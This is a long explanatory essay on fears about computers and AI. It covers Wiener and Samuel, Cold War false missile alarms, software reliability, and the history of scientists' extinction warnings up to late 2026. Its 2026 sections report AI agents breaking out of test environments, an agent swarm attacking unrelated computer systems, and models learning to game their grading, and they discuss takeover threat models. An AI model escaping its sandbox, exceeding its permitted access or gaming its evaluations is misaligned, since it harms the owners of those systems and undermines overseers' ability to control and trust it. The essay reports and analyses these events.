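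Samuel was a little less confident in his drafts and covering letter. In the letter, Samuel (1981) admitted that he found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review of someone he disagreed with so much. In a draft he accused people who shared Wiener's outlook of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Yet he also quoted Wiener's 1952 remark that machines were dangerous only as an embodiment of human stupidity, not because they had a will of their own, and called that conclusion still valid. Wiener had said much the same in 1964.

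According to the drafts, Wiener had been calmer in 1952 because he believed that computers would remain far more limited than brains, since their parts were so much bulkier. Samuel pointed out that engineers now expected to fit a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square, and thought this news would have greatly increased Wiener's fears. Samuel declared those fears unjustified just as the limitation that had reassured Wiener was disappearing.

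The verdict is good evidence against anyone who expected automation to bring ruin quickly, but Wiener gave no yearly figure for the risk. If the chance of catastrophe had been 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one from 1960 to 1981 would have been only about 11%. At 1% a year, it would have been 81%. Twenty-one years without a catastrophe are therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but very little evidence against a risk of 1%.

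Most of Wiener's claims were conditional. He warned about what would happen if people gave a fast, irrevocable machine a badly stated purpose, and above all if they let it decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Good results from computers in offices and laboratories don't test that warning. If governments left the launch decision to people, they did what Wiener had recommended, so their survival can't show that his advice was unnecessary. After the worst outcome, no one could have published a finding that it was necessary. In the 1964 interview, when asked whether people were changing their environment faster than they could adapt to it, Wiener said that they would know soon enough, or else they would not be there to know.

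Samuel also used the word "fears" to cover Wiener's separate worries about unemployment, foolish uses of computers and war. Being wrong about one would not make Wiener wrong about the others. By 1981, American warning computers had falsely reported Soviet missile attacks, so the record on war was less reassuring than Samuel suggested.

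## Did Cold War warning computers nearly start a nuclear war?

Cold War warning computers probably did not come close to starting a nuclear war. American and Soviet systems gave false warnings of missile attacks several times, but in each case on the public record, officers recognised the error within minutes and no leader ordered a launch. Even so, the alarms were the first real test of Wiener's warning about push-button war, because people had so little time to check them.

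One of the earliest false alarms came on 5 October 1960. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, writes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that the American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which its designers had forgotten to allow for.

### From sensor to president

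In 1980 two senators on the Armed Services Committee investigated the American warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a burning missile engine, and radars on the ground later tracked the missile. Something that causes a false reading on a heat sensor should not cause one on a radar, so each was a check on the other.

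Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data. They sent the results to the Pentagon, its backup command post, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one radar also sent their data directly to all the command posts, so officers there could compare NORAD's results with the original readings.

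When something looked suspicious, officers held a conference call, and there were three levels of call. The senators counted how often each took place.

| Type of conference | Who joined | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well | 2 | 2 |
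| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 | 0 |

Possible threats came up about twice a week, but officers escalated only four in eighteen months to a threat assessment. One of these, in March 1980, was caused by a real Soviet training launch, and the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the threat assessment conference call. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the call ended after five minutes, when officers had worked out that the missiles would land in Soviet territory.

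The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, counted five threat assessments in the same period, one more than the senators. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) dates the extra one to 6 June 1980. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the incident below the level of a threat assessment, so the senators' count is probably right. Neither inquiry could count every machine error, because nobody had kept records before June 1980. NORAD spokesmen estimated that its equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year.

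A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive history that draws on declassified records, reports that satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the older radars about 15. A missile from a submarine near the coast might leave only three to seven minutes. Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later became Secretary of Defense, said the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

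At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported that a submarine had launched a missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. No second radar confirmed the track, and the object turned out to be part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that he could have connected him and the president instantly, but that they would have had only uncertain data to base a decision on.

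How much this matters depends on what a government plans to do with a warning. Launch on warning is a policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. The alternative is to wait for nuclear explosions, which a computer error cannot fake, and then retaliate with the surviving weapons. Borning explains that launch on warning became attractive as missiles grew accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. He adds that a government would probably adopt the policy only in a crisis, because it would not trust the sensors enough to keep the policy in force all the time. It would then be relying on doubtful sensors when an error was most dangerous.

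The United States never declared launch on warning to be its policy, but kept it as an option. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that in practice American forces were "operationally geared" for it.

### The test scenario of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion and says that test software containing a simulated attack had somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

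In a report that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw within a minute that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Brown wrote that they conclusively ruled out an attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

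Ten fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces raised their alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown's account is the better evidence because he was writing privately for the president less than two weeks later, although he also had a reason to defend his department.

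The best-known story about the alarm comes from Gates. He wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. Kimball (2019) dates the same episode to June 1980, so the story should be treated with some caution. If Gates has the right date, officers had noticed the missing sensor readings within the first minute, but the warning still reached the White House before their doubts did.

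NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government installed a separate $16 million test facility, according to GAO.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC controller still ordered the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines, so they could escape if the attack proved real. Borning reports that this involved about 100 B-52 crews and that land-based missile crews went on higher alert. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later, the president's emergency command plane taxied into position for take-off.

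SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles on the way. The Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines. Hart and Goldwater found that officers had reason to disbelieve the warnings because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and command posts were seeing different attacks. Borning reports that the officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds.

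A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos. The messages had none of the standard checks for transmission errors, and NORAD's staff, though able to monitor the sky for missiles, had no display of what their own equipment was sending.

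Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because its emergency procedure was already under way, and it stayed in the air for several hours. A flight like this is harmless by itself, but it is an example of an emergency procedure continuing after people had made the judgement that should have stopped it.

NORAD left the equipment unchanged in the hope of reproducing the fault, which recurred on 6 June. Some bomber crews started their engines again. The suspect chip did not fail a third time in later tests, and when Brown reported this, Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside it.

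The remedies gave people better information. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for line tests. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings before alerting the bombers. According to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly ordered commanders not to move forces on NORAD's data unless the sensors confirmed it.

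### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one land-based missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the warning centre outside Moscow. Soviet radars could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon, so for the first minutes Petrov had no other sensor to check the satellites against.

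Petrov later said he had doubted a real attack would begin with so few missiles and had not trusted the new system. After about five minutes he reported a false alarm to his superiors, and the radars then detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

Petrov had no authority to launch a counterattack, although Gizmodo credits him with the decision not to launch one. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed it. Published accounts do not describe any Soviet nuclear forces being readied. They rely heavily on Petrov's memories, because there is no set of declassified Soviet records comparable to the American one.

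This was the most worrying of the three alarms. In the American cases the sensors were right and the equipment behind them was wrong, so checking the sensors directly showed that there was no attack. Petrov's sensors were wrong, so he had to guess how an enemy would behave. That kind of guess fails if the false attack looks realistic, as the American test scenario did.

The Soviet government kept the alarm secret for years. Borning looked for Soviet warning failures in 1987 but could not establish whether there had been any, and he thought the Soviet government was unlikely to reveal them. Counts of false alarms from this period therefore include mostly American ones.

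### Good checking or good luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people had corrected the electronic error. Starting bomber engines was a precaution, and an attack would have required many more steps under senior control. Borning was far more worried about the future, but agreed that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had come "nowhere near" a launch. In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and finds that the people in charge were, with rare exceptions, careful and responsible.

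GAO was less reassuring than the senators. It said in its 1981 report that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and in testimony four years later it said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither phrase means that anyone was about to fire a missile. GAO also reported in a 1985 summary that the false events had continued despite the repairs.

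In June 1980, American officers responding to a false alarm compared their screens with the sensors and telephoned each other, much as the system's designers had intended. The American alarms therefore don't fit very well with Chatham House's argument that the world has been lucky and that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. But the officers were lucky in their circumstances. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, points out that the same false alarm could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had taken place at the same time.

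Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites and the radars each falsely report a mass attack twice a year, for six minutes at a time. If the errors are independent, they will overlap about once in 11,000 years. But if one satellite error in a thousand comes with a matching radar error, because both have the same cause or because a real missile test makes the data harder to interpret, the two systems will agree on a false attack about once in 500 years. Almost all of the risk comes from these matching errors, and years of successful checking in peacetime provide very little evidence of how rare they are.

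Alarming reports can coincide by chance. Borning recounts that on one night in November 1956, during the Suez Crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American headquarters in Europe received four: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. A general reportedly feared that the combination might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear strike.

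An alert on one side can also look to the other like preparation for an attack. Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness on 3 June 1980, but when journalists asked whether another false alarm might set off a chain reaction, they would not rule it out. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting and was disturbed by his government's complacency about false alerts.

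The careful side gives the better account of what happened, but Sagan better explains the limits of the evidence. The four threat assessments in eighteen months, none of them during a serious crisis, show that trained people can catch such errors when they do not expect a war, but not that they would do so in a crisis.

### Could better engineering have solved the problem?

Borning doubted that it could. NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Engineers can guard against a failed chip by duplicating parts, but every duplicate will share a mistake in the specification, like the forgotten moon. Engineers usually find such mistakes by running a system for a long time under real conditions, but nobody had run the American and Soviet systems while both were on high alert, or could safely do so.

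Borning cites an estimate that fixing a software error has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new one. At those rates, engineers would need an average of 125 to 200 fixes to clear 100 errors, assuming they find every new error.

The physicist Richard Garwin was more optimistic. He proposed a system that could launch about 50 missiles unarmed when satellites reported a massive attack, and arm them in flight by coded command. He calculated that random noise would almost never imitate a 20-digit launch code. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it misleading, because it left out everything else that could go wrong. The plan relied on satellites without confirmation from the second kind of sensor, and Soviet officers who saw 50 missiles coming could not know they were unarmed.

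David Parnas, a leading software engineer, made a related case against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He resigned from the programme's computing panel in June 1985 and published his reasons that year in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. A bridge that can hold ten tonnes can also hold nine, but a program that has passed many tests can still fail completely on one untested combination of inputs. The defence would have to identify targets and decoys that an enemy had designed to confuse it. No realistic test was possible short of a nuclear war, and the war would be over before programmers could correct anything. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever justifiably trust the software, though he did not claim it was certain to fail.

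The panel Parnas had left replied that the software was feasible if engineers built the defence from loosely linked parts and tested each separately. This would make faults easier to find, but it would not show how the parts would behave together against an enemy's unknown tactics, which was Parnas's main objection. His argument applies less strongly to warning systems, because they run every day and officers can learn from the systems' ordinary mistakes. But it applies fully to a large attack during a war, the one situation these systems never meet in ordinary use.

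### Perimeter and the shortage of time

The Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s it deployed Perimeter, a semi-automatic launch system. According to the National Security Archive, the conditions for its use included nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the political and military leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit firing orders to missiles across the country. Russian records that could confirm how it worked remain closed.

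Blair was uneasy that Perimeter left launch orders to so few people with so much automation. The officers would have had little chance to consult anyone, since loss of contact was one of the conditions. But Perimeter also required nuclear explosions, so the satellite error of 1983 could not have met its conditions. A leader who trusted it would have had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. In that respect it was safer than launch on warning, though it involved fewer people.

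Shorter missile flights also reduced the time for checking warnings in the 1980s. Borning estimated that American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe could hit Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less. A check of just under six minutes, like the one in November 1979, takes up about a fifth of a 30-minute flight but about half of a 12-minute one. The remaining six minutes or so would have to cover reaching the leadership, making a decision and sending the order. Faster computers could shorten the analysis but not the time people needed to decide, and Borning warned that merging data faster and more automatically would leave people less time to check the results.

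The more promising remedy, which Odom argued for after the June 1980 alarms, was to depend less on the warning. His *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* compared the American war plan to those of Germany and Russia in 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and command posts that could survive even a very large attack, so that a president could respond when he chose and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

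## Which scientists have warned of extinction or war, and what did they claim?

Scientists have warned since at least 1993 that intelligent machines could make humanity extinct, and the heads of companies building AI have said the same since 2023. Almost none of them predicted a massive war. Wiener feared a badly instructed computer connected to nuclear weapons, but most later warnings are about a machine more intelligent than people, regardless of what it is connected to.

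### From Good to Hawking

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the usual starting point, although Good wrote in its first sentence that "the survival of man" depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

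Good did not explain why the machine would be docile. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", as he wrote in a biographical note that James Barrat later published in *Our Final Invention* (2013). He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, discussed the intelligence explosion in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He considered physical extinction possible, but thought it might not be the most frightening outcome, given the ways people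 treat animals.

Vinge's evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. He doubted that people could keep such a machine locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, each of their hours would give it 114 years to think, and it could devise helpful advice that would also set it free. This is Wiener's argument about speed applied to a machine trying to escape.

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would become more intelligent than people and that a takeover was therefore all but inevitable. He predicted that businesses would automate to save money and that arms races would push armies to give their robots more autonomy. The publisher promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty. John Durant, who reviewed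 the book for the New Statesman, asked why Warwick carried on with his research if he believed this.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up the research. His *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in April 2000, covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots, because the products of all three might copy themselves. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

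Joy also cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Leslie's estimate covered every cause, including disease and nuclear war, over the next five centuries. Joy left out the period, which made the risk sound much more alarming, since 30 percent over 500 years is about 0.07 percent a year.

Stephen Hawking told the BBC on 2 December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about an upgrade to the software he used to speak. He reasoned that AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. This repeated Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. Hawking was a physicist with no special knowledge of AI, and he gave neither a probability nor a date.

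### Two statements with many signatures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both signed it. So did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement gave no mechanism, probability or date for extinction.

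On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably. The introduction listed concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and disempowerment to national security risks and "even potential human extinction". The signatories again included Hinton and Bengio, now joined by Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but not Altman, Hassabis or Amodei.

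### September 2026

Insiders grew more worried in the months before September 2026. In June, Anthropic said that its model Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code and proposing research directions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, an Anthropic cofounder wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems.

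In *Pacing consensus*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) saw a consensus forming among AI companies by 6 September. Sloan quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They wanted the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*).

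Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, drew public attention when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Overton, *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*, 2026). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

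Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines. He called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also said researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. This was his own estimate, whereas Coxon was reporting what other people believed, and it runs to 2036, several years beyond the end of the decade that Coxon mentioned.

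Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that, in one of the summer's incidents, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

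Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that more capable agents with the same misalignment could cause a catastrophe. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. The most ambitious international agreement he suggested was a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, according to ABC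 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. He compared studying them to learn about alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair point about research, but it leaves out other benefits a pause in 2023 could have had, such as time to write laws. Amodei himself had complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that legislation takes years while AI changes in months.

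Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds AI models, wrote "Dario is right." In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes that Hassabis endorsed the call more cautiously. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated slowdown* (2026). The White House also objected.

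None of those who agreed proposed stopping AI development. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Commentators disagreed about whether the warnings were too strong or too weak. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but the September debate "absurd and irresponsible". Olson (2026) argued the opposite in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. The column's summary highlights Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

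### The Hinton Lectures and Qiushi

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a shorter timeline than Hubinger. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell..." (Forbes Australia, November 2026), he reasoned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

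Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published a similar warning that month in "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" (November 2026). The essay said that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026). The essay isn't evidence of new scientific findings, but it shows what the party is willing to print and that the fear has spread beyond American companies and their critics.

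### Extinction, takeover or catastrophe?

| Warning | Outcome named | How it would happen | Evidence offered | Probability and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Humans left far behind; extinction only in his 1998 note | Machines design better machines | Reasoning alone | More likely than not by 2000; passed |
| Vinge, 1993 | End of the human era, possibly extinction | Machines outthink their keepers | Hardware trends | Means within 30 years, passed in 2023; outer limit of 2030 still open |
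| Warwick, 1997 | Rule by machines | Commercial and military competition | Trends and his own robots | Cat-level robots by 2002, passed; smarter than humans by 2007–2047, open |
| Joy, 2000 | Extinction | Machines and organisms that copy themselves | Other people's forecasts | Leslie's 30%, for all causes; computing forecast for 2030, open |
| Hawking, 2014 | "End of the human race" | AI redesigns itself faster than humans evolve | Comparison with evolution | None |
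| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Extinction | Not stated | None in the statement | None |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Anything from obsolescence to extinction | Companies build superintelligence | The companies' stated goals | No probability or date for a disaster |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Death of all humans | Superintelligence that nobody can align | The lack of a plan | Over 10% by 2036; open |
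| Amodei, September 2026 | Takeover of the internet, then greater damage | Swarms of misaligned agents | The summer's incidents | Possible by March–September 2027; open |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Models learn to game their training | Signs that they already do | "High" by November 2029; open |
| Hinton, November 2026 | Loss of control | Superintelligence arrives before anyone can control it | His reading of recent progress | Sooner than expected; no date |
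| Qiushi, November 2026 | Threat to human survival | Intelligence explosion | Models escaping constraints | None |

The forecasts whose dates have passed were all about what machines would be able to do. Good, Vinge and Warwick expected progress too early, which is a reason to distrust their timing. But nobody in the table predicted extinction by a year that has since passed, so the missed dates are little evidence about whether capable machines would be dangerous. Until 2026 scientists based their warnings mostly on reasoning and trends, and now they also cite things that AI systems have done. Those incidents are direct evidence of misaligned behaviour, but a catastrophe resulting from such behaviour is still a forecast.

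The outcomes also differ. A takeover might leave everyone alive, and a botnet that wrecked the internet would be a catastrophe but not a takeover. In "My views on 'doom'", a post from April 2023, Christiano put the total chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%. Even the death of most people would not be extinction. His 2026 warning was a much weaker claim than a prediction that everyone will be dead in three years.

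News coverage blurs the same distinction. Amodei attached a date only to the botnet, but the headline on Olson's column calls his essay an "AI apocalypse warning". Amodei had been more careful in June, when he distinguished biological weapons that could threaten millions from AI misbehaviour that in extreme cases "could even threaten humanity itself".

War is nearly absent from these warnings. The 2023 statement mentions nuclear war only as a comparison, and the 2025 one refers to "national security risks". Warwick described an arms race but predicted rule by machines as the outcome. In a May 2014 newspaper article, Hawking and three colleagues noted that armies were considering autonomous weapons, but they did not predict a war. Christiano came closest to giving a probability of war. In a 2023 post, he gave a 9% chance that most people would die from causes other than a takeover, such as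 more destructive war or terrorism, during the upheaval after people build powerful AI. The best-known forecast of a gigantic war comes from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, and few prominent scientists have repeated it.

### Do company leaders warn for their own benefit?

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI and for putting "enormous technological and economic power" in Anthropic's hands (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). An older suspicion is that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this suspicion and denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

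Palihapitiya has a point about the effect of a slowdown. If a rival is six months behind Anthropic and both companies halve their speed, the rival needs a year to get to where Anthropic is today. A slowdown that everyone obeys protects the leader, and Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also wanted the government to block sales of advanced chips to China and to require safety tests, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

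This is a good reason to examine the rules Anthropic wants, but a much weaker reason to disbelieve the warning. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Neither can have invented the danger to sell a product he did not yet have, although both may have found it useful since.

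People with little to gain have said much the same. Good and Hawking had no AI company to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to leave the company and said he was quitting the industry. A wish for favourable regulation doesn't explain what these people say, though they can still be wrong, enjoy attention or be attached to an idea they have defended for years.

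People on the other side have financial interests too. Zuckerberg runs a company that would have to slow down, and a venture capitalist may do better without new rules. If a financial stake disqualified people from the argument, hardly anyone who knows the leading models well could take part.

Amodei's motives matter most where outsiders can't check the evidence. His claim that AI is rapidly accelerating its own development relies largely on what companies report about themselves, so readers have to trust him to some extent. His account of the OpenAI incident requires less trust because METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated it. The first step of his plan, putting outside evaluators inside the companies, would further reduce the need for trust, so it is the hardest step to dismiss as self-serving.

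Companies' actions are also evidence of what they believe, and that evidence is mixed. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, a costly decision. But Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January Amodei had listed AI companies themselves among the risks. Karpf's question about who should set the pace is a good one whether or not Amodei is sincere.

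### What is a signature evidence of?

The 2023 statement was easy to endorse, even for people who disagreed about the size of the risk. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone could sign it, but so could someone who thinks the chance is 1%, since 1% of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, enough to rank with pandemics. The signatures therefore show that many leading researchers take the risk seriously, but not how large they think it is.

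The signatures aren't independent evidence either. Many signers had read the same books and talked to each other, so a thousand signatures might reflect a handful of arguments. The organisers also publish only the names of people who agreed. That 1,000 employees signed Pacing the Frontier is an impressive sign of dissatisfaction inside the companies, but it doesn't show what share of the workforce agrees. The signers also asked for tools to slow AI development rather than declaring extinction likely. A survey that asks a defined group of researchers the same question at least records those who disagree.

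Who signs a statement also matters. Bengio has expert knowledge of neural networks that Prince Harry lacks. The royal and political signatures on the 2025 statement are better evidence that a ban on superintelligence has support across political divides.

A signature is more informative when it commits the signer to something. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 sentence, which required nothing specific of them. The 2025 statement would have required their companies to stop working towards superintelligence.

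## What does the public fear, and how has that changed?

Most Americans tell pollsters they are worried that AI could threaten humanity. But few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them, and more Americans fear people misusing AI than machines acting on their own. Pollsters have seldom repeated a question, so it is harder to tell how the fear has changed. The polling company YouGov did repeat one, and found that worry about extinction rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives.

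### The first surveys of computers

In 1963, Robert S. Lee carried out one of the first large studies of what Americans thought of computers. He apparently drew on it for a December article in the trade magazine Datamation (1966), which reported that 3,000 personal interviews had revealed "a public uneasiness" over the computer's supposed ability to think.

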